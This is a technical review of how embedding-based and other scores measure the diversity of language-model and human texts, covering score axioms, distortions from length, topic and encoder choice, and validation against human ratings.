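The case against mean pairwise distance depends on the encoder. The score did badly on variety and balance with MiniLM, reasonably well on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and well on balance but badly on variety with E5. It was also among the six scores that averaged at least 0.9 on every component, with little variation, on the simulated points in 384 dimensions. Su and colleagues rely mainly on MiniLM because the other two encoders are built for search, where distances needn't reflect similarity of meaning. This is a good reason, but many people use such encoders to measure diversity, and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is the default in the *diversity* package.

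A likely cause of the weak results on variety is that mean pairwise distance changes little when there are already many categories. If the topics' embeddings were perpendicular, going from 10 topics to 50 would raise it only from 0.90 to 0.98, and noise in real sentences can easily hide part of that change. The advice is therefore most convincing for large sets with many topics, since mean pairwise distance still responds strongly in a set with two or three ideas.

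Each item in the benchmark is also a single sentence, and the benchmark uses its topic as a proxy for its meaning. Fifty answers to one prompt usually share a topic, and EmbDivBench doesn't test whether a score can detect that they say different things about it. Its sets are also much larger than most samples of model output, which matters for Chamfer distance. When the number of topics rises from 10 to 50, the number of sentences per topic falls from 1,000 to 200, so each sentence has fewer close neighbours. This probably helps Chamfer distance track variety, and the effect may be weaker when each idea occurs only a few times.

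The benchmark checks only the order of the levels. A score that rises from 6,898 to 6,902 gets a perfect result as long as it rises at every step, so Graph Entropy's first place doesn't mean that its values are easy to interpret. The Vendi Score is better for reporting how much diversity changed because its unit is easy to interpret.

Cluster inertia came second on the Wikipedia sentences, but other evidence is less favourable. Zhu and colleagues had two Llama 2 models generate datasets at 21 sampling temperatures, assuming that higher temperatures give more varied text. The rank correlation between cluster inertia and temperature was between 0.71 and 0.97 in seven of the eight combinations of model, task and prompt, and −0.11 in the other. The Vendi Score, DCScore and the share of distinct n-grams all stayed above 0.97. The n-gram result suggests that the test is easy, which makes the failure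 of cluster inertia more worrying. EmbDivBench also set K to 200, which can't be used with only 150 outputs.

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, selected 53 datasets of 10,000 instructions each, trained a model on each dataset, and compared the datasets' diversity scores with the models' quality. The sum of pairwise distances was barely affected by duplicated instructions, because distant pairs dominated it. Nearest-neighbour distance penalised duplicates too heavily. These findings support the doubts about mean pairwise distance, which ranks sets of equal size exactly as the sum does. They also count against using Chamfer distance alone. But a trained model can improve for reasons unrelated to diversity, as Su and colleagues point out.

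Rankings can change with the encoder, so the safest check is to repeat the comparison with several encoders. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* recomputed the Vendi Scores for one of its models with five encoders, and the paper's main conclusions held.

### Three axioms

Mironov and Prokhorenkova approach the choice of score mathematically. For sets of a fixed size, they propose three axioms that any diversity score should satisfy:

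- Monotonicity: if some distances grow and none shrink, the score rises.
- Uniqueness: replacing a duplicate with a text that isn't in the set yet raises the score.
- Continuity: tiny changes in the distances never make the score jump.

None of the existing scores they examined satisfies all three.

| Score | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | yes | no | yes |
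| Chamfer distance | no | no | yes |
| Vendi Score | no | no | yes |
| Share of texts that are different | no | yes | no |

In one of their examples, the Vendi Score breaks monotonicity. Three embeddings lie on a circle, with angles of 0.6 and 1.4 radians between neighbours. Moving the third another 0.1 radians away from both others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. Part of the reason is that, with cosine similarity, two embeddings that point in exactly opposite directions have a Vendi Score of 1, as if they were identical. Cosines between texts are rarely strongly negative, so this treatment of opposite directions seldom matters in practice.

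Graph Entropy and MST dispersion aren't in their table, but both also fail monotonicity. If four texts are all 0.3 apart and the distance between one pair increases to 0.6, Graph Entropy drops from 4.39 to 4.28. MST dispersion doesn't change when a distance outside the minimum spanning tree increases.

In a set of three texts, A and B are 0.55 apart, B and C are 0.08 apart, and A and C are 0.93 apart. Under uniqueness, replacing B with an exact copy of C should lower the score, but the mean pairwise distance rises from 0.52 to 0.62, the Vendi Score from 1.86 to 1.89, and DCScore (with τ = 1) from 1.34 to 1.39. The copy of C is further from A than B was, which outweighs the loss of the small difference between B and C.

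Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two scores that satisfy all three axioms, but both are NP-hard, meaning that no known method computes them quickly for large sets. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, found a more practical one for points in ordinary (Euclidean) space, which includes embeddings. Each point covers the space around it, most strongly nearby, and the score is the total coverage, with overlaps counted once. For two points at a straight-line distance r, it is

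1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²),

which runs from 1 for identical points towards 2 for distant ones. The user has to choose σ, the distance scale on which points count as different. Exact calculation is fast in up to three dimensions. For embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, a randomised method gives an approximation in time proportional to the number of texts. Ban and colleagues tried the score on small constructed examples and on image embeddings, so its usefulness for text is still unknown.

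The axioms also conflict with the idea of balance. Suppose a set contains the texts A and B and one spare copy of A. By uniqueness, moving the spare copy to a point very close to B raises the score. As that point approaches B, continuity implies that a set with a spare copy of B scores at least as high as one with a spare copy of A. The same argument holds with A and B swapped, so the two scores must be equal. Repeating this for every spare copy shows that 97 copies of one story plus three other stories must score the same as 25 copies of each.

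In *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2024) similarly require that adding a duplicate leave a score unchanged, and they criticise the Vendi Score for failing this requirement. Two texts with perpendicular embeddings have a Vendi Score of 2, which drops to 1.89 when a copy of one is added.

Whether the Vendi Score's breaking of the uniqueness axiom is a fault depends on the purpose. Mironov and Prokhorenkova use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably, and someone searching for candidate molecules loses nothing if a good one appears twice. But a reader who gets the same story 97 times out of 100 would hardly call the model as varied as one that produces four stories equally often. A score that measures how repetitive a model is should respond to these proportions, so breaking the axiom is not in itself a reason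 to reject the Vendi Score.

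## How length, topic and style distort embedding scores

Every embedding score is based on distances between texts, and these distances reflect the texts' length, subject and style as well as their ideas. With some encoders, length alone can make a set of texts seem more or less diverse.

### Texts in a narrow cone

Many encoders place all texts in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. If embeddings pointed equally often in all directions, unrelated texts would have an average cosine of about 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) documented anisotropy in the word embeddings inside three language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine close to 1. If random pairs average 0.99, two items with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair, although 0.95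 would normally mean that they are nearly identical.

The same thing happens with whole texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, paired Reddit comments at random and found a mean cosine of 0.924 with DeBERTa-v3, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet). BGE and mpnet were trained on sentence similarity. DeBERTa was not, and its embedding of a text is the average of the text's token embeddings. On invoice data, *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) also found extremely high average cosines with DeBERTa, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for sentence encoders. The average also depends on the texts. With mpnet, it was only 0.02 on Stack Exchange answers.

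An encoder can work well even if its embeddings lie in a narrow cone. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, embedded the same sentences with three encoders that perform about equally well on practical tasks. The mean pairwise distance was about 0.2 with e5-large, 0.6 with bge-large and 0.8 with mpnet. Search depends only on the order of the distances, so these differences in size don't affect it, but they do change a diversity score. A mean distance of 0.2 in one paper and 0.8 in another could therefore come from the same texts.

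### Why a shared component dominates the mean

Let m again be the average of the embeddings, each scaled to length 1. Rearranging the formula for remote-clique gives

mean pairwise cosine = (n|m|² − 1) / (n − 1),

which is almost exactly |m|² for a large set. Anything that all the embeddings have in common survives the averaging and makes m longer, while their differences partly cancel out.

To see how much this matters, split each embedding into a part that all texts share and a part of its own:

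xᵢ = a c + √(1 − a²) uᵢ

Here c is the shared direction, uᵢ is perpendicular to it, and both have length 1. If ū is the mean pairwise cosine of the texts' own parts, then

mean pairwise cosine = a² + (1 − a²) ū.

Suppose a² is 0.92 and the own parts are unrelated, so ū is 0 and the mean cosine is 0.920. If the texts become noticeably more alike and ū rises to 0.1, the mean cosine rises only to 0.928. The score can't distinguish this from a rise in a² to 0.928 with the own parts still unrelated, because that also gives a mean cosine of 0.928.

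If *a* is the same for every text, the shared part only narrows the range of scores, and a more diverse set still gets a better score. The ranking becomes unreliable when *a* varies with something other than content, such as length.

In the Reddit data, a single direction accounted for 99.9% of the mean cosine with DeBERTa, 99.4% with BGE and 94.4% with mpnet.

### Longer texts look more alike

Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 150, 80, 40, 20 and 10 words. Shortening the comments from 150 words to 10 lowered the mean cosine similarity from 0.968 to 0.904 with DeBERTa and from 0.612 to 0.452 with BGE. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend. As distances, the DeBERTa figures are 0.032 and 0.096, so the same comments look three times as diverse when shortened. BGE's result shows that training a model for sentence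 similarity doesn't always prevent length effects.

Averaging explains much of this. An encoder combines the embeddings of all the parts of a text, and the more varied those parts are, the more their differences cancel out. Suppose a text's embedding is the average of k sentence embeddings whose own parts are all perpendicular. The cosine between two such texts is then

a² / (a² + (1 − a²)/k).

With a² = 0.5, it is 0.50 for single sentences, 0.67 for two-sentence texts and 0.91 for ten-sentence texts. The effect is weaker for real texts because they mostly stay on one subject.

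To separate length from content, Gao and colleagues lengthened each sentence by repeating it, joining it to the sentences that followed, or joining it to random sentences from the same collection. On scientific abstracts, joining ten random sentences reduced the mean pairwise distance about three times as much as repeating one sentence ten times, and joining consecutive sentences had an effect in between. Most of the effect therefore comes from long texts mixing more content. This also applies to the test on Reddit comments, because cutting a comment to ten words removes content as well as length.

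Repetition alone can still have a large effect on some encoders. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, trained a small encoder on short questions. The cosine similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42 when each question was repeated 100 times. They concluded that such an encoder spreads texts evenly only within the range of lengths it was trained on. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, call the clustering of long texts "length collapse" and attribute it to the attention mechanism, which smooths out more of the differences between tokens as a text gets longer.

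Language models differ a lot in how much they write. StableLM's news summaries, for example, were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. When scored with DeBERTa or BGE, StableLM's summaries would probably look less diverse even if their content varied as much as GPT-4's.

### A trend that length produced

In August 2026, Fengming Liu published a study of 6.06 million comments written between 2019 and 2025 on two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. The study reported that conservative users, but not progressive users, began to write more alike after the release of ChatGPT. Liu withdrew the claim in November in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

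The original measure was the mean pairwise cosine of DeBERTa embeddings for each group and month. Conservative users' comments in r/AskConservatives shrank from an average of about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022, then stayed near that length. Because DeBERTa embeddings make shorter comments look more diverse, the measured similarity fell until 2022 and then levelled off. The analysis fitted a straight line to the months before December 2022 and extended it into the following years. The line kept falling after the data had levelled off, and the analysis counted the gap as a rise in similarity of 0.0081. In the truncation test, the change in similarity from 10 to 150 words was eight times as large.

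Liu and Shu measured how much of the result could come from length alone. They replaced every comment in a large sample with a random comment of similar length from any group and month, and repeated the analysis. This placebo keeps the lengths but discards the topics, authors and dates. Averaged over fifty repetitions, the placebo's monthly series for conservatives had a correlation of 0.97 with the real one. In the real data, the shift was 0.0089 larger for conservatives than for progressives. In the placebo data, the difference was 0.0072, or 81% as large.

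The replacement comments were real, so the short ones may have differed from the long ones in content as well as length. Liu and Shu therefore ran a second test in which they sampled comments for every group from the same pool of long comments and cut them to the lengths observed in that group and month. In this test, length alone reproduced 78% of the difference.

To correct for length, they divided the comments into five bands by word count, calculated the mean cosine within each band and averaged the five results. With mpnet and all 6.06 million comments, the difference between conservatives and progressives was 0.00 standard deviations. With DeBERTa, the bands also reduced the difference, from 3.96 standard deviations to 1.09, which was no longer significant.

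This doesn't prove that the two groups changed equally, because the comparison between them could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.5 standard deviations, according to Liu. The result for conservatives alone is more informative. Their similarity shifted by 0.13 standard deviations (95% interval −0.21 to 0.48), compared with 0.96 by the original measure. But when Liu began the series in 2021 instead of 2019, similarity in r/AskConservatives rose for both groups, and more for progressives (0.85) than for conservatives (0.61).

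The corrected measure can still detect a change. If H_LL and H_RR are the mean cosines within the left and right camps and H_LR is the mean cosine between them, the squared distance between the camps' average embeddings is approximately

H_LL + H_RR − 2H_LR.

In r/AskConservatives, the distance between the two camps within length bands fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022, so they became more alike before ChatGPT existed. The placebo distances stayed below 0.001 throughout, so length can't explain the fall. The same formula can measure how far apart two language models' answers are.

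### Longer answers on Stack Exchange

Liu and Shu repeated their tests on 575,000 answers posted on eight Stack Exchange sites between January 2018 and March 2024. With DeBERTa, similarity on two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. The placebo jumped by even more, 1.90 and 2.09 standard deviations, and almost nothing remained of the increase after Liu and Shu accounted for the placebo. Without that check, a researcher could easily have reported the increase as homogenization by AI.

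Here the answers had grown longer, from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. On Reddit, the false result came from comments that had stopped shrinking. The direction of the length effect also depends on the encoder. On Stack Exchange, similarity rose with length under DeBERTa, fell under mpnet up to about 40 words, and barely changed under BGE. A researcher therefore can't predict the direction of the error without testing the encoder on the texts being studied.

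### Which studies are at risk

Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that use embeddings to measure homogenization or diversity. They used each study's encoder, design and handling of length to rate its risk of a length artefact. The table shows how many studies they rated as medium risk or higher.

| Encoder | Comparisons at one time | Comparisons over time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model not trained for similarity | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
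| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Sentence encoder | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

Six of the twelve studies of change over time are at risk, compared with four of the nineteen others. Average text length often changes over the years, and as far as Liu and Shu could verify, none of the twelve adjusted its similarity scores for length. Liu and Shu based the ratings on their judgement, and the ratings cover only whether a study is exposed to the problem. Showing that a particular result is wrong would require that study's data.

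### How centring can reverse a real effect

A common remedy for anisotropy is to centre the embeddings (subtract the average embedding of all the texts from each one) and then rescale them to length 1. This removes the part they share, but it can also reverse a real effect.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. One group worked without AI, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. The researchers compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, using cosine similarity multiplied by 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to up to five raised it by 0.72. Scores in the group without AI spanned 8.1 points.

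Liu and Shu re-embedded the stories with their three encoders. Without centring, the effect of one AI idea ranged from 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations across the encoders, compared with 0.56 in the published data. After centring and rescaling, the effect reversed with all three, to between −0.23 and −0.39, so the stories written with AI looked more diverse.

A small example shows how this happens. Imagine six stories as points on a flat map, two from each group, with the average of all six at (0, 0):

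| Group | Positions | Distance between the two stories | Cosine after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | (2, 3) and (2, −3) | 6 | −0.38 |
| One AI idea | (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) | 4 | −0.60 |
| Up to five AI ideas | (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) | 4 | −0.60 |

The AI-assisted stories are closer together, but their lower cosine makes them look less alike. They are nearer to the overall average (2.2 units away, compared with 3.6), partly because two of the three groups had access to AI, which shifts the average towards them. Rescaling stretches the shortest vectors most, which exaggerates the small differences between the AI-assisted stories. In the real data, their centred vectors were 0.31 to 0.61 standard deviations shorter than those of the other stories.

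Straight-line distances avoid the problem, because subtracting the same vector from two points doesn't change the distance between them. When Liu and Shu used the squared distance from each story to the average of the others in its group, they found the original effect again, at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. For embeddings of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so ordinary remote-clique doesn't need centring.

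The AI-assisted stories were also 10% to 17% longer. After controlling for length, the effect measured with DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.06), which is weaker evidence. Random assignment doesn't remove a length effect if the treatment makes people write more.

### Shared news and a shared voice

Texts also get higher similarity scores when they are about the same subject. Liu and Shu chose 30 US political events in advance and tracked the weekly similarity between comments from different discussions on the same forum. Around an event, similarity rose by 1.3 to 2.1 units, where one unit is a typical weekly deviation. The increase had disappeared by the sixth week. Similarity between comments within the same discussion didn't rise, which suggests that more people were discussing the news but not that they were discussing it more similarly.

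The largest jump in r/AskALiberal, 13.3 units, came in the week of 7 October 2023. A comparison of before and after ChatGPT's release would include this jump in the post-release change, although it has an obvious other cause.

Liu and Shu tried to separate topic from style by finding the main direction in which each week's comments varied and using its strength as a measure of the shared agenda. That measure explained 78% of the weekly variance in similarity in r/AskALiberal and 44% in r/AskConservatives. Part of this follows from the calculation, because the mean cosine is a sum over such directions. The event study is better evidence. Liu and Shu present their analysis as a demonstration of the problem and don't claim to have solved it.

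A company that tracks the diversity of its chatbot's answers to real users would see the score drop whenever many users ask about the same event. Measuring answers to a fixed set of prompts prevents this.

### The encoder determines what the score measures

An encoder trained to represent style can give a very different result from one trained to represent meaning. In July 2026, Su and colleagues used their *emb-diversity* package to compare 826 human essays with 826 LLM essays on the same questions. Their semantic encoder was mpnet, and their style encoder came from research on representing style independently of content. Higher values mean more diversity:

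| Encoder and essays | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | Graph Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic encoder, human essays | 0.825 | 89.0 | 5539.1 |
| Semantic encoder, LLM essays | 0.824 | 83.8 | 5538.9 |
| Style encoder, human essays | 0.348 | 3.3 | 5369.2 |
| Style encoder, LLM essays | 0.089 | 1.57 | 5319.6 |

With the semantic encoder, the LLM and human essays have almost the same mean pairwise distance. With the style encoder, the mean distance for the LLM essays is about a quarter of that for the human essays. Scores from different encoders aren't comparable, so the table doesn't show that the human essays vary more in content than in style.

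The semantic result also doesn't show that LLMs produce ideas as varied as people's. Each set contains one essay per question, so nearly all the distance between essays probably comes from the questions, which are the same for both sets. Testing the variety of ideas would require several essays on each question. The questions can't explain the gap in style as easily, but the comparison doesn't control for essay length, and many people wrote the human essays, while the LLM essays probably come from only a few models.

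Some essays may also be longer than an encoder can process. The *emb-diversity* package can split a long text into chunks and average their embeddings. This lets the end of the text count toward the score, but averaging can make long texts look more alike.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) makes a similar comparison for computer code, using 61,565 submissions to contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning platform. Burtch compares the submissions by weighted counts of code tokens and by embeddings meant to reflect what the code does. After ChatGPT's release, the token-based distance between submissions to the same contest began to fall by about 0.0017 a month, while the embedding distance did not change significantly. Burtch concludes that AI has made the wording of code more uniform without narrowing the approaches behind it.

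The distances alone don't establish that contrast. The 95% interval for the change in the embedding trend runs from −0.0021 to 0.0006, so the embedding distance could have been falling just as fast. Burtch also centred and rescaled the embeddings before computing these distances. The effective-rank results, which involved no rescaling, are more convincing. The token-based rank went from rising by 0.050 a month to falling by about 0.110, a change of −0.160 (interval −0.239 to −0.081), while the interval for the change in the embedding-based trend was −0.019 to 0.106.

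### A procedure for comparing two models

These steps adapt Liu and Shu's protocol to a comparison of two language models on the same prompts:

1. **Report the random-pair baseline.** Pool the outputs of both models for all prompts, draw random pairs and average their cosines. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 pairs. If the baseline is 0.9, the score has little room left to reflect meaning.
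2. **Use an encoder trained for sentence similarity.** Cut some of the longer outputs to several lengths and check that the mean cosine stays roughly level.
3. **Compare within length bands.** Divide the pooled outputs into five bands by word count, score each model within each band, and give the bands equal weight.
4. **Run the placebo.** Replace each output with a random one of similar length from the pool, compute both models' scores again, and repeat this about fifty times. Report the average difference next to the real one.
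5. **Repeat the comparison with several encoders.** Express each difference in standard deviations, because the encoders' scales differ.

Each length band needs enough texts. Splitting fifty answers evenly into five bands leaves ten per band, or only 45 pairs. The Vendi Score and Chamfer distance also depend on the number of texts, so each band needs the same number from both models. The Vendi Score still needs length control, since Liu and Shu found that it behaved like the centred measure.

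Neither the bands nor the placebo works if one model's answers are nearly all longer than the other's. No band would contain enough answers from both models. In the placebo, most replacements would come from the same model as the original, so a real difference in content could look like an effect of length. In that case, it is better to collect new outputs by asking both models for answers of a set length.

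Significance tests can also produce too many false positives. When Liu and Shu simulated Reddit data with no change in length and no real effect, their time-series test gave p < 0.05 in 10% to 15% of runs, rather than the expected 5%. To compare two models, one can shuffle the model labels within each prompt and recompute the difference many times, which shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

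## Checking scores against human judgement and text quality

No set of texts comes with a known true diversity, so nobody can check a score by comparing it with the right answer. Researchers can instead build sets that differ in diversity by design and see whether the score puts them in the right order. EmbDivBench does this with topics in large collections of sentences. An older framework does it with several answers to one prompt, which is closer to how most people use these scores. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, describe the procedure:

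1. Choose a prompt and a setting that controls diversity.
2. Have a model or a person write a set of answers at that setting.
3. Repeat this for many prompts and several values of the setting.
4. Compute the diversity score of every set.
5. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and the settings.

The test assumes that the setting controls diversity. If it doesn't, even a good score will correlate poorly with it. Top-k sampling, which restricts a model to the k most probable next tokens, is an example. On story endings, no automatic score correlated above 0.23 with k, although the same scores had correlations of 0.64 to 0.76 with temperature.

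### Varying the temperature or the ideas

Tevet and Berant ran two tests on three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a sentence from its first three words.

In decTest, a language model writes sets of ten answers at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. A higher temperature raises the probability of improbable tokens, so it should produce more varied sets.

In conTest, a crowd worker writes five answers that differ as much as possible in content and structure, then picks one and rephrases it five times. The five different answers count as a set with high content diversity, and the five paraphrases as a set with low content diversity. Each task has 100 sets of each kind.

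One prompt was "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The varied set includes "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?", while the paraphrases include "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". The paraphrases clearly all give the same answer. But their n-gram diversity, leaving out n-grams that span two replies, is 3.73 out of 4, against 3.88 for the varied set, because they repeat only four words and one 2-gram, "it was".

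Other crowd workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. The table gives rank correlations for stories, replies and sentence completions, in that order. The last column covers a harder version of conTest, explained below.

| Score | decTest | conTest | McDiv_nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n, averaged over n = 1 to 5 | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.04, −0.01, 0.12 |
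| BERTScore | 0.69, 0.87, 0.88 | 0.59, 0.49, 0.40 | 0.37, 0.34, 0.38 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.65, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.60, 0.75 |
| Human raters | 0.69, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.70, 0.84 |

Distinct-n does best on decTest and poorly on conTest because decTest varies temperature, while conTest varies meaning. At a low temperature, a model often writes the same sentence again and again. For a story about a fire next door, four of five sample endings at a temperature of 0.25 were "It was a fire." A score can detect this repetition without measuring meaning. In conTest, even the paraphrases use varied wording, so counting words helps much less. A high correlation with temperature therefore shows that a score detects repeated wording, but not that it detects repeated ideas. Tevet and Berant also conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of the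 answers, since people did worse than distinct-n at inferring the temperature.

The correlations in the two tests aren't directly comparable. conTest has only two levels of diversity, so even a score that separates them perfectly, with no ties, has a Spearman correlation of only √3/2, or 0.87. The raters' 0.85 on stories is close to that limit. Tevet and Berant therefore also report the share of sets that the best single cut-off would classify correctly, where guessing gives 50%. On stories, this accuracy was 95% for the raters, 90% for Sentence-BERT and 77% for distinct-n. On replies, the raters' lead over Sentence-BERT was smaller, at 81% to 79%.

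The Sentence-BERT score is the mean pairwise cosine similarity with its sign reversed, so it ranks sets exactly as remote-clique does. Its success on conTest is consistent with EmbDivBench's advice against mean pairwise distance, because that advice applies mainly to large sets with many topics. conTest only tests whether a score can distinguish sets containing one idea from sets containing about five.

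### Removing the help from wording

Distinct-n still had a correlation of 0.57 on conTest's stories, so the paraphrases must have repeated more words than the varied answers did. To remove this difference, Tevet and Berant collected a larger dataset, McDiv, with about 6,000 sets, and selected a subset called McDiv_nuggets. They sorted the sets by distinct-n, divided them into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of high- and low-diversity sets from each group, so distinct-n has a correlation of almost exactly zero in the subset. The values in the table differ slightly from zero because they come from samples of 200 sets per task, the only ones with human ratings. The raters' accuracy was 85% to 94%, and Sentence-BERT's was 79% to 88%.

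The paraphrased answers also differ from the others in a way unrelated to diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measured how well a language model could predict the first ending in each of 200 story sets. The model needed 1.15 bits per byte for the low-diversity sets and 0.98 for the high-diversity ones. It had not seen the other endings in the set, so diversity can't explain the gap. The workers seem to have chosen unusually specific or dramatic endings to paraphrase, such as a player scoring the winning point. This could make a score that responds to unusual content look better or worse at detecting diversity than it is.

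A small conTest on one's own prompts is an easy way to check a score before relying on it. Randomly choosing which answer to paraphrase would avoid the problem with dramatic endings. The two kinds of set should also have similar lengths, because the varied endings in the 200 story sets were about six bytes longer on average.

### Getting useful ratings from people

Tevet and Berant compared several ways of asking people to rate diversity. Rating a whole set at once worked better than rating the similarity of every pair and averaging. On the replies in decTest, whole-set ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with temperature, compared with 0.74 for the averaged pair ratings, and rating 200 sets cost $360 instead of $1,120. Raters in the pilot found it hard to judge sets of more than ten answers.

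Raters had trouble separating wording from content. When Tevet and Berant asked only about variety of form in conTest, the ratings still correlated with the difference in content, at 0.35 to 0.56. They interpret these low values as showing that form varied about equally in both kinds of set. For replies, however, the correlation was 0.56, close to the 0.63 for overall diversity, so the raters may have let content influence their answers. A human rating of "stylistic diversity" is therefore weak evidence about style alone.

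### Counting contradictions

Cosine distance treats disagreement like any other difference. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, propose a score that looks for it directly. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Their score runs a trained inference model on every pair of replies in both directions and adds up

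+1 for a contradiction, 0 for neutral, −1 for an entailment.

A higher score means the replies are more diverse. Suppose two replies agree with a speaker in different words and a third disagrees. The two that agree entail each other, which adds −2. Each contradicts the third in both directions, which adds +4, so the total is 2. Three paraphrases would score −6. A variant called Confidence NLI Diversity replaces each 1 with the probability the model assigns to its predicted label, so a contradiction predicted with low probability counts for less.

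Stasaski and Hearst tested the score on Tevet and Berant's Reddit replies:

| Score | decTest | conTest |
|---|---|---|
| Inference score | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Inference score with confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Inference score with neutral counted as +1 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Human raters | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The confidence variant had the highest correlation of any automatic score on conTest, but the confidence intervals for it, Sentence-BERT and the human raters overlap. This result, from 200 sets, doesn't establish that inference works better than embeddings. Counting neutral pairs as diverse helped on decTest and hurt on conTest, which suggests that neutral decisions partly reflect differences in wording.

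Contradictions may also matter less than the score's design implies. When Stasaski and Hearst compared the score with human ratings of the conTest replies, its confidence variant had a correlation of 0.64. The number of entailments alone had a correlation about as strong, at −0.65, while the number of contradictions reached only 0.46. Most of the useful information therefore seems to come from recognising paraphrases.

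The score suits replies that can agree or disagree with each other. A story about a volcano and one about a divorce neither entail nor contradict each other, so a set of unrelated stories could score 0. The score is also a sum over n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so only sets of equal size are comparable.

### How predictable each text becomes after the others

Khoriaty and colleagues measure diversity by using a language model as a compressor. If a set repeats itself, a model that has read the other answers should find the last one easy to predict. For answers r₁ to rₙ to a prompt p, the progressive conditional surprise is

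aₖ = −log₂ P(rₖ | p, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) / (length of rₖ in bytes),

where P is the probability that the language model gives to the answer. The researchers average aₖ over many random orders of the answers and use the last value, aₙ. They then multiply it by a coherence term C, which is 2 to the power of minus the average surprise when the model sees each answer alone. The final score is C × aₙ, and higher means more diverse.

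Suppose each answer takes 1 bit per byte on its own, so C is 0.5. If the answers are paraphrases and the last takes 0.3 bits per byte given the others, the score is 0.15. If the answers differ and the last takes 0.9 bits per byte, the score is 0.45. The score needs no embeddings, and in principle it can detect any pattern the model can pick up from the earlier answers.

Khoriaty and colleagues computed it with the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on Tevet and Berant's data. The table shows the accuracy with the best cut-off, again for stories, replies and completions:

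| Score | conTest | McDiv | McDiv_nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| C × aₙ | 83%, 67%, 79% | 72%, 72%, 85% | 63%, 65%, 79% |
| Sentence-BERT | 90%, 79%, 82% | 87%, 83%, 90% | 80%, 76%, 85% |
| Distinct-n | 77%, 68%, 68% | 74%, 74%, 75% | 51%, 51%, 51% |

Sentence-BERT is more accurate than the new score in all nine comparisons, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The paper reports the gap as 3.7% to 21.0%, which is relative to Sentence-BERT's accuracy. On the full McDiv dataset, the new score also does slightly worse than distinct-n on stories and replies. These results may still be too favourable to the new score, because the researchers chose the formula after seeing how it performed on the same benchmark. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, although the researchers call that run preliminary.

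The formula was fixed before it was tested on four stages of the open model OLMo 2, which makes this test more independent. On 150 prompts, the average score fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after preference training and 0.281 in the final version. The drop from 0.329 to 0.286 is described as significant in the paper's text but has a p-value of 1.0 in its table. The table is probably wrong, because the reported effect size is far too large for that p-value with 150 prompts.

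### Do different kinds of score agree?

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers use a model's judgements instead. According to Khoriaty and colleagues, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) used GPT-4o in place of crowd workers. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of creative prompts, uses a trained classifier with 79% accuracy to decide whether two answers are equivalent. A diversity score may agree with such labels because it shares the labelling model's mistakes.

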